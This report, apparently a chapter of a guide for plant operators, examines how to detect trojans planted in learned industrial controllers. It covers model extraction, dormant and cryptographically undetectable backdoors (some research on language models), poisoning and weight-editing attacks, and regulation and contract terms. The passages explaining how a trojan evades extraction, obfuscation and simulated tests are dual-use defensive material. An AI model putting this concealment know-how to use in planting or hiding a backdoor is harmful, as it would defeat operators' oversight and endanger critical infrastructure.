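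With 50 sensors, once the operator finds a kink, measuring all 50 slopes on each side of it takes 102 queries. If the unit's input weights are *w* and its output weight is *a*, the slopes on the two sides differ by *a* × *w*. This gives the input weights up to a common factor. The factor's size doesn't matter, because doubling *w* and the unit's constant while halving *a* leaves the network's output unchanged. The operator needs more queries to find the factor's sign, because it isn't yet known on which side of the kink the unit is active.

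In a deeper network, the operator recovers one layer at a time. Once they know a layer's weights, they can calculate its output for any query and treat that output as the input to the next layer. Errors grow with each layer, and the operator can't freely set the inputs to later layers.

Carlini and colleagues recovered a network with one hidden layer and about 100,000 weights in 3 million queries. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most 3 × 10⁻⁸ on any input. A network with two hidden layers and 4,000 weights took about 371,000 queries. At one query per second, the first recovery would take 34 days and the second just over four days.

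In the 2020 method, the time needed to determine the signs grew exponentially with the number of units in a layer. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) reduced this to polynomial time. It demonstrated the sign step on a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million weights, but assumed the sizes of the weights were known. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) improved the recovery of those sizes. For each of eight layers, its copy matched the original on at least 95% of the input space, while earlier methods barely got past three layers.

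Another extension, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), used only the network's final label to recover nearly a million weights from a network with four hidden layers. An operator could in principle apply this method to a controller that only switches a pump on or off.

Limited output precision is a serious obstacle at a plant. The 2020 method assumes that the tester can choose any real-valued input and read the output to many digits. Suppose a line across the pump controller's input range crosses 300 kinks, spaced about 0.33% of the range apart. To measure the slope between two kinks, the operator subtracts two nearly equal outputs. Rounding to 16 bits can change the difference by 0.0015% of the output range, which changes the slope by up to about 0.5% of the output range per full input range. A single unit may contribute no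 more than that to the slope. If the controller rounds its command to a whole percent, the error is several hundred times larger.

These attacks also assume a network without memory, so a controller that has one would at least need a reset before each query.

### What a copy leaves out

Extraction can recover only what affects the answers. Suppose a trojan checks 50 digits against a secret pattern and feeds the number of matches, *m*, into a unit that outputs

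max(0, *m* − 49).

This unit outputs 1 when all 50 digits match and 0 otherwise. While it is off, small changes in the inputs have no effect through it, so the operator sees no kink and recovers no weights. The units that compute *m* switch on and off often, but they affect the network's output only through the dormant unit, so their kinks are invisible too. If the 3 million extraction queries were random, the chance that any of them matched the pattern would be about 1 in 380 million.

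A trojan with a larger trigger region can also escape detection. To save queries, the operator looks for kinks by comparing slopes at points along a line. If the slopes and outputs fit a single straight line, the operator assumes there are no kinks in between. If a robot's trigger region is a 20 cm square near its charging station, the search could miss it when no query falls inside the square. Extraction therefore needs a query inside the trigger region, just as an ordinary test does.

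Carlini and colleagues could check their copies against the original weights. An operator doesn't have those weights and can't prove from matching answers, however many, that it has found every unit.

A copy without the trojan can still be useful. If it closely matches the supplied controller on ordinary inputs, the operator can run both side by side and raise an alarm when their commands differ. This would reveal even a signature trojan as soon as it changed the command. A copy as accurate as those from 2020 should cause very few false alarms. The operator could also let the copy run the plant, but it would repeat the original's training errors and any trojan coarse enough to affect the answers to the extraction queries.

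### Trojans that stay hidden from someone with the weights

Some trojans are undetectable even with full access to the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this in 2022 for certain simple networks, including those that use random Fourier features. To build one of these, a developer draws a set of random waves and learns only how strongly to weight each one. An attacker draws the waves from a slightly different distribution, then trains the model as usual. The proof assumes that continuous learning with errors, the problem of finding a hidden pattern in noisy data, is too hard to solve efficiently.

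An operator can defend against this attack by choosing the random numbers and repeating the training. This requires the training data and code, so the weights alone are not enough.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to any training method, provided the supplier obfuscates the finished network to hide how it works. The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a strong form of obfuscation that makes it infeasible to tell which of two programs was obfuscated, if both are the same size and always give the same outputs.

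A standard argument shows how this can hide a trojan. Let *G* be a function that turns a 128-bit key into 256 bits that look random.

1. Add a check to the clean network that activates the trojan if the input contains a key *k* with *G*(*k*) = *s*, where *s* is a random 256-bit string.
2. *G* can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so almost certainly no key passes the check. The program then behaves exactly like the clean network, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable.
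3. Replace *s* with *G*(*k*\*), where *k*\* is a key that only the attacker knows. The trojan now works, but an efficient tester can't tell *G*(*k*\*) from a random string, and so can't tell this program from the previous one.

The trojan in the paper is also non-replicable, unlike Goldwasser and colleagues' trojan for random Fourier features.

For an operator, the most important assumption is that honest suppliers obfuscate their networks too. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that suppliers have good reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. But if most suppliers of pump controllers deliver ordinary weights, an obfuscated network stands out and the operator can refuse it. The researchers describe their constructions as purely theoretical and leave practical versions to future work.

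### Trojans that the training data does not show

Some attacks leave no wrong commands in the training data, so an auditor could compare every recorded command with the reference controller's and find no errors. In several TrojAI rounds on malware detection, the test team planted trojans by adding triggers only to harmless files, which kept their correct "harmless" labels. The network learned to associate the trigger with safety, so malware with the same trigger could be classified as harmless. In a pump log, the equivalent might be an odd valve position that appears only in rows where full speed is the right command.

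Trojans added after training leave no trace in the training data. InfrectroRL, the weight-editing attack by Vyas and colleagues, takes minutes on a graphics processor. It was about as effective as leading attacks that corrupt the training process, and it evaded BIRD and SHINE, two detectors designed for reinforcement learning. BIRD depends on a value network that has learned to expect a reward for the trojan, which it would not learn from untampered training.

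Attackers can edit other kinds of networks in the same way. Reese and colleagues describe an attack on language models that needed only 15 clean examples and their altered versions, and its success rate was often close to 100%.

TrojanentRL, the other attack by Vyas and colleagues, corrupts the component that stores the agent's experience during training. This component alters observations and rewards before the network learns from them. An auditor who examines only the original simulator data would miss the changes, and would also have to inspect the training software.

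The supplier can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights as soon as training ends, and the operator can compare it with the fingerprint of the delivered file. This detects later edits, such as tampering in transit, but not edits the supplier made before taking the fingerprint.

An operator with the data, code and random seeds can instead repeat the training on their own computers. If the training is exactly repeatable, the new weights should match the delivered ones bit for bit, and any edit made after training will show up as a difference. Training on graphics processors often gives slightly different weights each time, so a mismatch may not be due to tampering. In that case, once the operator has checked the training software and data for trojans, they can use the newly trained controller as a reference or install it instead of the supplier's.

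## What suppliers hand over in practice

An operator gets only as much access as the supplier agrees to provide. Individual cases show what buyers receive and how they test it, but not how common trojans are, because a dormant trojan would leave no sign.

### A learned controller at a chemical plant

Since 2022, the synthetic rubber company ENEOS Materials has used a learned controller on a distillation column at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber. The controller sets two valves that operators used to adjust by hand about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible.

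The supplier is Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, which developed the reinforcement-learning algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS described the project at a Yokogawa conference in 2026. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored, the companies proceeded in four steps:

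1. They built a simulator from the plant's own data and trained the controller in it.
2. Engineers compared the controller's actions with plant data and their own knowledge of the process. If its behaviour was hard to explain, they went back to training.
3. For six months, the controller only made recommendations. Operators reviewed them and typed the settings they accepted into the plant's control system.
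4. The controller then took over the valves, within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks (automatic safety shut-offs) stayed active, and operators could switch back to conventional control at any time.

The first autonomous run lasted 35 days, with no manual takeover and all products within specification. Over the following year, steam use was about 40% lower than under manual control. In March 2023, Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS would officially adopt the controller. Sakura says the controller has run for more than four years without problems caused by the model. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, four years without failure imply an 80% chance of a fifth under ordinary operation.

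If the operators reviewed one recommendation every 15 minutes during the six-month review, they saw about 17,500. By the 3/*p* rule, that many independent tests would show that ordinary operation triggers a trojan less than once in 5,800 recommendations. But successive recommendations resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker than that.

Reviewers also have to recognise a bad command, which is difficult when a good controller behaves unexpectedly. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35-day run to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

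Yokogawa put a revised version into service in April 2022, at most ten weeks after that run ended. If the revision drew on data from the run, it cannot have gone through another six-month review before going into service. In that case, a trojan added in the revision would have received much less scrutiny than one in the original.

ENEOS supplied the data, helped refine the controller and watched it for months, so it knew more about the training than a buyer of a sealed unit would. The published accounts don't cover who can inspect the trained parameters. Sakura's principle was that the AI model was "never the only safety barrier", and ENEOS also relies on limits and interlocks that work whether or not the controller contains a trojan. These would not necessarily stop a trojan that wasted steam while keeping the column safe.

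### Acceptance tests and test benches

Buyers of control equipment commonly test it twice. In a factory acceptance test, the buyer's engineers watch the unit undergo an agreed list of tests at the supplier's premises. A site acceptance test follows once the unit is installed. Some buyers also use a hardware-in-the-loop bench, which connects the real controller to a simulated plant. The simulator sends the controller the signals it would get from real sensors and reads back its commands.

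| Setting | What the tester can do | Speed | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory acceptance test | Run an agreed list of tests on the real unit | Real time | Restart the unit |
| Site acceptance test | Watch normal operation and try some safe disturbances | Real time | Restart, which may interrupt the plant |
| Hardware-in-the-loop bench | Choose queries and rollouts for the real unit | Real time | Restart the unit |
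| Compiled copy of the control software | Choose queries and rollouts for the copy | Depends on the computer and the simulated plant | Restore a saved state, if the copy supports this |

A restart may not reset a trojan that keeps a count of operating hours in permanent storage.

Site tests have to avoid dangerous states, which may be the ones an attacker would choose. NERC, which writes reliability standards for North American power grids, raised a similar concern about older solar and wind plants. It argued that field tests to build detailed models of these plants would deliberately stress them, which could endanger the grid. FERC, the US energy regulator, accepted this argument in its *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026).

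Time for testing is also short. In *Leveraging Hardware-in-the-Loop (HIL) Testing to Improve Model Fidelity and Accuracy*, a presentation for a maker of test benches, Ashok puts the cost of delays in connecting a new power plant at several thousand dollars a day. An operator who wants to add a month of random tests would have to justify that expense.

### Compiled inverter controllers

The closest precedent for testing a sealed learned controller comes from inverters, which turn the direct current from solar panels or batteries into alternating current for the grid. Engineers usually write an inverter's control law by hand. Manufacturers keep it secret, but grid operators need to know how the inverter will react to a fault, so many manufacturers supply a compiled copy of the control software that runs in a simulator without revealing its source code.

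Han, Cervantes Martinez and colleagues tested one such copy in *Towards Grid Code Compliance Testing at Real-Time Speeds* (2026). Most of them work for OPAL-RT, which sells real-time simulators. The copy contained the real inverter's firmware, and only its inputs and outputs were visible. It calculated new commands 6,000 times a second.

Han and colleagues first tested the controller on its own with a series of queries, replaying recorded inputs and comparing its outputs with the recording. They then connected it to a simulated electrical circuit, which made each test a rollout. Simulating 60 seconds took 120 seconds in ordinary simulation software and 60 seconds on OPAL-RT's system. The power and voltage results from the two differed by less than 1%.

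At the slower speed, the 3,000 rollouts needed for a 1-in-1,000 trigger would take 100 hours if each lasted a minute. Queries can be much faster because they skip the circuit. If a controller with 50 inputs and no memory answered 6,000 queries a second, an operator could cover every combination of six sensors at ten levels in about 93 minutes, compared with 386 days at the pump station's rate.

An inverter controller does have memory, so the tester needs a way to reset it. Two international engineering organisations, IEEE and CIGRE, have designed a common interface for compiled controllers that makes this possible. A simulation proceeds as follows:

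1. The simulation software reads a list of the controller's inputs, outputs, adjustable parameters and internal variables.
2. At each sampling instant, it passes in the current measurements and the simulated time.
3. The controller calculates its commands and stores its internal variables in memory that the simulation software manages.
4. The software applies the commands to the simulated circuit and moves on to the next step.

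Because the software manages the controller's memory, it can save a snapshot of a simulation and restart from it any number of times. In one of Han and colleagues' tests, the fault came 12 seconds into a 15-second run. At the slower speed, testing 3,000 variations of that fault would take 25 hours if each run started from the beginning, but 5 hours if each started from a snapshot taken just before the fault. Snapshots would also help a tree search such as Plan2Cleanse, which keeps returning to earlier states.

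The stored variables give the operator slightly more than query-only access. A variable that rises by one every cycle and never affects a command would be worth asking the supplier about. But a dishonest supplier can keep a trojan's counter elsewhere in the program's memory, where the operator won't see it and restoring a snapshot may not reset it.

The interface also tells the controller which of two types of simulation it is running in. The controller needs this information because the two types require different calculations, but it would also let a trojan stay dormant during every simulated test. A supplier could also leave the trojan out of the copy.

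The operator has the compiled file, and a specialist could try to work out the program from it. AEMC, the commission that makes the rules for Australia's electricity market, notes a concern that third parties could recover confidential information from encrypted models in this way. If the controller were a neural network, the file would have to contain its weights in some form.

Most inverter tests check compliance with grid rules and do not look for unknown behaviour. Han and colleagues' automated suite applies 13 disturbances lasting 43 seconds in total, including voltage dips of various depths, high and low grid frequencies, and weaker grid connections. It can find ordinary faults, such as a possible violation it flagged when the inverter disconnected at about a fifth of normal voltage.

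These tests would be a poor way to search for trojans, however. They follow a published standard, IEEE 2800, so an attacker can design a trigger that none of them contains. Even if 13 tests were chosen at random, they would have a 95% chance of hitting a trigger only if each test had at least a 21% chance of containing it.

### Who must supply a model

Australia has some of the most detailed rules. The *Power System Model Guidelines* (2023) from AEMO, the country's energy market operator, generally require a company connecting a power plant to supply two kinds of model. An RMS model describes relatively slow changes in voltage and power. An EMT (electromagnetic transient) model calculates the electrical waveforms themselves, often in steps of microseconds.

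AEMO requires source code for the RMS model but accepts a compiled file for the EMT model. It recommends that the EMT model contain an encrypted copy of the code that runs in the hardware. Since July 2024, compiled files must also work with snapshots.

Few people see the source code. The rule text in AEMC's *National Electricity Amendment (Generating System Model Guidelines) Rule* provides for encrypted models to go to AEMO and the network companies, and for source code to go to AEMO. In its *PSMG Draft Determination and Report* (2018), AEMO told manufacturers worried about trade secrets that nobody else was entitled to the code. AEMO revised the guidelines in September 2025 but described the changes as minimal in its *Power System Model Guidelines (PSMG) and Data Sheets Consultation* (2025).

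The source code that AEMO can read is for a simplified model, which the supplier can write separately from the inverter's firmware, so a trojan in the firmware may not appear in that code. The compiled EMT model is more likely to contain the trojan, but nobody outside the manufacturer can easily read it.

In the United States, the FERC order approved a NERC standard that requires the owners of larger inverter-based plants to give grid planners EMT models. The standard makes an exception for older plants whose manufacturer no longer supports such a model. Six grid operators objected that the exception shifts the work to planners, who have neither the knowledge nor the access to do it, and removes a reason for manufacturers to maintain their models.

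NERC replied that planners could use a generic model with settings from similar plants. FERC kept the exception, but owners must document that the manufacturer's support has ended. A generic model may be good enough for planning, but it cannot reveal a trojan because it contains none of the manufacturer's code.

Ireland's grid operator, EirGrid, also requires EMT models for some equipment (*EMT Model Specification for Converter-based Reactive Support Systems*, 2025). Under these rules, grid operators get copies of control software that its makers would rather keep private. The rules cover inverters because inverters can destabilise a grid. A water company that buys a learned pump controller would have to negotiate with the supplier for a compiled copy.

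### Checking the model against the equipment

The NERC standard distinguishes two checks on whether a model matches the installed equipment. Validation compares simulation results with measurements, and verification compares the model's structure and settings with the equipment's documentation.

Texas has used both for several years. Its grid operator, ERCOT, requires manufacturers' EMT models to match measurements on real hardware. This test is not specific to a site, so different projects can submit the same report if they use the same inverter (ERCOT, June 2022). ERCOT also told plant owners to prove that the settings in the field match those in the model, using either screenshots of the settings or a report signed by the manufacturer (ERCOT, February 2022). In August 2026, ERCOT described its process as well aligned with the new NERC standard.

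These checks are designed to catch honest mistakes. A test on one inverter does not detect a trojan added to a later batch, and a screenshot of the settings does not show the program that uses them. Relying on a signed report means trusting the manufacturer.

AEMO's guidelines require a comparison of the model with factory tests and, later, with measurements at the plant. After a disturbance, the plant's measured power may differ from the model's by up to 10% of the total change, and only 95% of the samples have to meet this limit. If the response takes two seconds to settle, the exempt 5% amount to a tenth of a second, in which a controller like the one Han and colleagues tested would issue 600 commands. Other criteria restrict the size of peaks and the timing of fast changes, but small or brief deviations could still pass.

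The tolerances exist because even models supplied in good faith are imperfect, and some have been badly wrong. PNNL, a US national laboratory, writes that inaccurate models have several times led to wrong predictions of inverter stability. It cites the Blue Cut Fire of August 2016 in California, when the grid unexpectedly lost 1,200 megawatts of solar power. Ashok adds that NERC's reports on disturbances near Odessa, Texas, point to weaknesses in factory acceptance tests and model validation. Some models had incorrect settings, and others left out protective functions that the real equipment had.

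An operator who finds a difference between a compiled copy and the installed unit should therefore first suspect a wrong setting or an outdated version. AEMO requires each EMT model to state its own version and the firmware version it represents, which makes such mistakes easier to find. The owner must also submit a revised model when new firmware changes how the plant responds. This rule depends on the owner knowing that the response has changed, and a dormant trojan would not change it in any routine test.

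### Undocumented radios in inverters and batteries

In May 2025, Reuters' *Rogue communication devices found in Chinese solar power inverters* reported that US energy officials were reassessing the risk from Chinese-made equipment after unexplained communication devices were found inside some inverters. The report described hidden functions in the equipment's communications, not in its control law. It relied on two unnamed people, one of whom said that undocumented devices, including cellular radios, had also turned up in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months.

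Inverters commonly allow remote access for updates and maintenance, and utilities typically install firewalls to block direct communication with China. The two people told Reuters that the undocumented devices could let someone bypass those firewalls.

pv magazine's *Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters* (2025) told its readers that it could not verify the information. The security expert Bruce Schneier was more critical. Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for more details and named sources.

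Reuters could not determine how many inverters and batteries the officials had examined, so even if its report is accurate, it can't be used to estimate how common hidden devices are, let alone trojans. An undocumented radio also does not prove bad intent, since a manufacturer might have left it in from another version of the product.

The German broadcaster DW reports no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid. But Chinese manufacturers have supplied the hardware for more than 220 gigawatts of Europe's solar capacity, and DW quotes an estimate that control of about 10 gigawatts could cause major disruption. Ten gigawatts is equivalent to two million household inverters of 5 kilowatts each. Australia's guidelines don't require a model for plants below 1 megavolt-ampere, which is about 200 times the size of such an inverter.

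Query tests are unlikely to find a hidden radio. A compiled copy of the control software does not include the inverter's circuit boards, and a bench test of the real unit varies only the inputs that the tester knows about. The operator can look for a radio by opening the unit or measuring its transmissions. Measuring transmissions would miss a radio that stays silent during the test, but an engineer with the circuit diagram could still find it on the board.

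## What contracts and regulation can require

Some laws already require makers of AI systems to disclose training data, source code and even weights, in most cases to a public authority or an appointed assessor. An operator who wants to examine a controller usually has to negotiate access in the purchase contract.

### Which controllers the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act puts its main duties on the provider of a "high-risk" system. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A plant operator who buys a finished controller is normally only a deployer, the Act's term for a professional user.

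A learned controller can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. It can be a "safety component" in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, as listed in Annex III (in the copy published by the law firm Hannes Snellman). It can also be a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment under certain EU product laws, such as some pressure equipment. Annex III does not list chemical plants like the one in Yokkaichi, so only the second route could apply to that plant's controller.

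In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the definition of a safety component. A system used only for optimisation, efficiency or automation no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier therefore can't avoid the Act just by marketing the pump station's controller as an energy saver. But if an independent float switch stops the pump before the tank overflows, the supplier can argue that a controller failure endangers nobody. Good protective equipment may thus weaken an operator's legal claim to information. The European Commission has drafted guidelines on classification (Paul, Weiss, *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*), but they are not legally binding.

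The high-risk duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for the product route. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to a model rather than to each unit, so a supplier that sells one pump controller in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones afterwards without meeting the new duties. The Regulation's explanation of this rule does not specify whether newly trained weights count as a design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, which may help a municipal water company.

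The Regulation exempts machinery from most of the AI Act but requires the Commission to add matching rules to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission has yet to write these rules, which could cover a pump sold with a built-in learned controller.

### Who may see what under the AI Act

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation. *Annex IV* (2024) lists the required contents, including the system's architecture, the training methods and a description of the training data. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page also lists the software and firmware versions. The documentation is for authorities and notified bodies, which are independent organisations that assess products, and the customer has no right to it.

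| Who | What they can see | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (Article 13) | Instructions for use, with the intended purpose, tested accuracy, known risks and how to read the logs | Details of inputs and training data only "when appropriate" |
| Provider who builds in a bought component (Article 25) | Whatever information and technical access the written agreement specifies | Must be enough for the provider to comply with the Act |
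| Notified body (Annex VII) | Documentation, data sets and, as a last resort, the trained model and its parameters | Only where the law calls for a notified body |
| Market surveillance authority (Article 74) | Documentation, data sets and, as a last resort, source code | Only as far as its tasks require |

According to the European Commission's *Annex 7* page, a notified body can see the parameters, or weights, on a reasoned request after it has exhausted all other reasonable means. This rule will not help the pump station, because suppliers of AI for critical infrastructure under Annex III assess their own systems. It matters for the product route, although manufacturers there can sometimes avoid a notified body by applying official standards.

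Under *Article 74*, authorities can likewise obtain source code only as a last resort, when they need it to assess whether the system complies and tests based on the provider's data and documentation have proved insufficient. The *Complete legal library*, an online edition that includes the 2026 changes, still lists access to data, documentation and in some cases source code among their powers. An operator who suspects a trojan can complain to the authority but has no right to see what it finds.

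Article 25 is more useful to an operator who becomes a provider. A water company becomes one if it commissions a high-risk controller and puts it into service under its own name. The developer must then sign a written agreement giving the company the technical access it needs to comply. The 2026 amendment added fines for breaching this duty. An operator also becomes a provider if it turns an ordinary AI product into a high-risk one, for example by using a general-purpose controller as a safety component. The original supplier must then give it "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation", unless the supplier had clearly ruled out such use. In return, the operator takes on all of a provider's duties, including the technical documentation and the conformity assessment.

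Article 15 comes closest to naming trojans. It requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures against data poisoning (tampering with the training data) and model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training). Its general duty concerns attacks by "unauthorised third parties". That wording fits an outsider corrupting the simulator, but not a provider planting a trojan itself. The article does not prescribe a particular test.

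### The Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that connect to a network or another device, so it should apply to most plant controllers, whether or not they count as high-risk AI. Its main duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to deliver products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, provide security updates, and keep a software bill of materials, which lists the software components in the product. A supplier who plants a trojan breaks the first rule because the supplier knows about the trojan, but the rule does not help anyone find it.

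Authorities can demand the component list and the manufacturer's internal documents. The operator sees the list only if the manufacturer chooses to share it. One duty, in force since 11 September 2026, already requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the authorities within 24 hours and to inform affected users. An operator could therefore learn of a trojan after someone has used it at another plant, if the manufacturer recognises what happened.

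The 2026 Regulation also amends the AI Act so that a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. For most controllers, the manufacturer can make the necessary declaration itself, so the supplier's own assessment may be the only one that considers poisoning.

The NIS2 Directive, which EU countries apply through their own laws, requires medium-sized and larger operators in energy, drinking water, waste water and several other sectors to manage the security risks of their direct suppliers. They must consider each supplier's vulnerabilities and development practices. The directive encourages them to include security measures in their contracts but does not list the terms. It gives them no access to a controller, though they can cite it when asking a supplier for information. Authorities can inspect the operator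 and ask for evidence, so the contract should allow the operator to share what the supplier discloses with them.

### American grid rules and official guidance

In North America, the binding rule for the supply chain of grid equipment is NERC's standard CIP-013. NERC's *Cyber Security* (2024), the final draft of its third version, requires grid companies to have a plan for buying equipment and software. The plan must cover six topics:

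- notice of security incidents at the vendor
- a coordinated response to such incidents
- notice when a vendor's employee should lose access
- disclosure of known vulnerabilities
- checks that software is authentic and unaltered
- control of the vendor's remote access

The second version of NERC's standard, in effect since October 2022, has the same six topics. The fifth is the most relevant here, but it covers only checks that a file comes from the vendor and that nobody changed it on the way, so a file with a trojan planted by the vendor would pass. NERC states that the standard does not cover the actual terms of a contract or whether the vendor keeps to them. The standard applies only to systems with a high or medium impact on the bulk power grid, so it does not cover a water company's pump station.

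NERC is working on a fourth version of the standard because FERC's *Order No. 912* (2025) found gaps in the existing rules. According to Johnson's *2025-06 Project Update* (2026), the draft would require companies to assess particular products as well as vendors. They would also have to reassess a product before installing it if the last assessment is more than 24 months old for high-impact systems, or 36 months for medium-impact ones. The standard must be completed by 21 May 2027 and takes effect at least 18 months after approval. If FERC approved it on that day, it would apply from January 2029.

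The most specific official advice on contracts is voluntary. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) comes from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all. It advises operators to demand the following from vendors:

- explicit details of AI features, and a software bill of materials
- the supply chain of the AI models, such as where the vendor hosts them
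- notice if the vendor finds signs that the AI can act inappropriately
- the option of running the product without a constant internet connection
- control over when AI features are on or off

The last of these limits the harm from any trojan, even one that no test can find. The component list is of limited help, because CISA sets the same minimum contents for AI as for other software, and a file of weights may appear as a single component.

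CISA also recommends testing first on dedicated equipment, then on realistic systems with real hardware, and notes that virtualised controllers can speed up the testing. It advises against letting AI actively control equipment without a human in the loop. At the pump station, a person could not approve all 86,400 commands a day, but could approve the permitted range of speeds or any change of operating mode.

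### Standards for industrial security and safety

CISA writes that current international standards for AI are mostly suited to office computing, and AI may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure. Most established standards for industrial equipment predate learned controllers.

IEC 62443 is a series of security standards for industrial control systems. Part 4-1 sets rules for how suppliers develop products, including threat analysis, tests with malformed inputs, and checks on outside components. Part 4-2 sets technical requirements, such as verifying updates and moving outputs to a predetermined state when normal operation fails. Compliance is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. A certificate shows that an assessor reviewed the supplier's process or the product's security functions, but it does not give the operator access to the controller.

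The functional safety standard IEC 61508 deals mainly with equipment failures and design mistakes. It calls for a security analysis where deliberate harm is foreseeable, but gives no method for finding a planted behaviour in a network. A 2024 technical report from ISO and IEC, TR 5469, discusses how to use AI in or near safety functions, and distinguishes AI that makes safety decisions from AI that cannot affect them because separate equipment constrains it. The report is guidance, and the two organisations have been developing a more detailed specification, TS 22440, to follow it.

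| Text | Force | Mentions training data? | Mentions weights? | Closest it comes to trojans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Binding, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Yes | Yes, as parameters | Data poisoning and model poisoning |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Binding, in full from December 2027 | Only in connection with data poisoning | No | Exploitable vulnerabilities |
| NIS2 | Binding through national law | No | No | Suppliers' vulnerabilities |
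| CIP-013 | Binding for larger grid systems | No | No | Authenticity of software |
| CISA guidance | Voluntary | Yes | No | Data poisoning |
| IEC 62443 | Voluntary unless a contract or law requires it | No | No | Malicious code in general |

None of these texts requires a supplier to give the operator a copy of the controller for testing, so the operator has to ask for one.

### A software copy with a reset

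Requiring the supplier to provide a software copy of the controller improves testing more than any other contract term that leaves the weights secret. The operator can run the copy on their own computers, reset it to a known state, and send it any number of queries. Ten million queries take about 116 days on the supplier's hardware at one per second, but less than three hours on a copy that answers 1,000 per second. If all ten million answers are clean, the operator can be 95% confident that the trigger probability is below about 1 in 3.3 million.

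| Sensors in the trigger, at 10 levels each | Random queries for a 95% chance of a hit | Supplier's hardware, 1 per second | Software copy, 1,000 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 million | 35 days | 50 minutes |
| 7 | 30 million | 347 days | 8 hours |
| 8 | 300 million | 9.5 years | 3.5 days |
| 9 | 3 billion | 95 years | 35 days |

In the same time, testers can use the copy to find triggers that involve three more sensors. They still won't find a trojan triggered by a 128-bit checksum, because a factor of 1,000 makes no practical difference to that search.

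The contract can require the copy to reproduce the installed unit's commands exactly, and allow the operator to run the two side by side. If the supplier leaves the trojan out of the copy, the first command the trojan changes in the plant will differ from the copy's, revealing a breach of contract. A more careful attacker would include the trojan but keep it dormant whenever the copy runs faster than real time. To prevent this, the operator should cut the copy off from the computer's clock and network, and supply the time as an ordinary input.

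Suppliers will object, fairly, that unlimited queries let a customer steal the design. At 1,000 queries a second, the 3 million queries that Carlini and colleagues used to recover a network of about 100,000 weights would take 50 minutes. A limit on queries would protect the supplier but also defeat the purpose of the copy. A contract that forbids the operator to rebuild or resell the controller, with penalties for doing so, would be better. The supplier could also keep the copy on a locked computer at the plant.

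In the EU, the Software Directive of 2009 entitles a lawful user to observe, study and test a program while running it, and voids contract terms that remove this right. The directive doesn't require a supplier to provide a copy. US courts have enforced contractual bans on reverse engineering, so an American operator should get written permission for the planned tests.

### Exact outputs and a complete list of inputs

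The operator should ask for the controller's commands at full precision and for a list of everything that can influence them, including clocks, counters, stored values and maintenance messages. Precise commands allow the operator to measure slopes and run guided searches. The list shows which inputs the tests have to vary.

The supplier should also guarantee that the command depends on nothing outside the list. The operator can test this by resetting the copy, repeating the same listed inputs, and changing only other things, such as the computer's date or the number of restarts. If the command changes, that would prove a breach, whatever the cause. The test could still miss a hidden counter that needs ten million cycles to take effect, or a trigger built entirely from listed inputs.

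Exact records take little storage. The pump station's 50 readings and a 32-bit command take up 104 bytes per second, or about 3.3 gigabytes a year. A copy of the controller that handles 1,000 cycles a second can replay a year of records in under nine hours. After an incident, the operator can reproduce the suspicious command in front of the supplier.

The supplier may object that precise outputs make the design easier to copy. The contract can limit full precision to the test copy and let the installed unit round its commands to the precision the pump needs. Testers comparing the two side by side then have to round the test copy's outputs in the same way.

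### Version hashes and retests after updates

The contract can require the supplier to state the hash of every version of the controller, so the operator can check that the installed file is the one that was tested. A hash is a short value that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, and with a secure formula nobody can feasibly build a second file with the same hash. Under ETSI TS 104 223, one of the technical standards that CISA lists, developers should publish hashes of the model components they hand over.

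A sealed unit can display any hash its maker programmed into it, so a hash check is reliable only if the operator loads the file onto the hardware or a trusted chip hashes the file when the unit starts. Even then, a matching hash shows only that the file is the one that was tested, and that file may still contain a trojan the tests missed.

Each new version needs new tests. At ten million queries per version, the operator could test at most three updates a year on the supplier's hardware. With a software copy, the operator can replay last year's log through the old and new versions overnight, run the random queries the next morning, and ask the supplier to explain every difference between the two versions.

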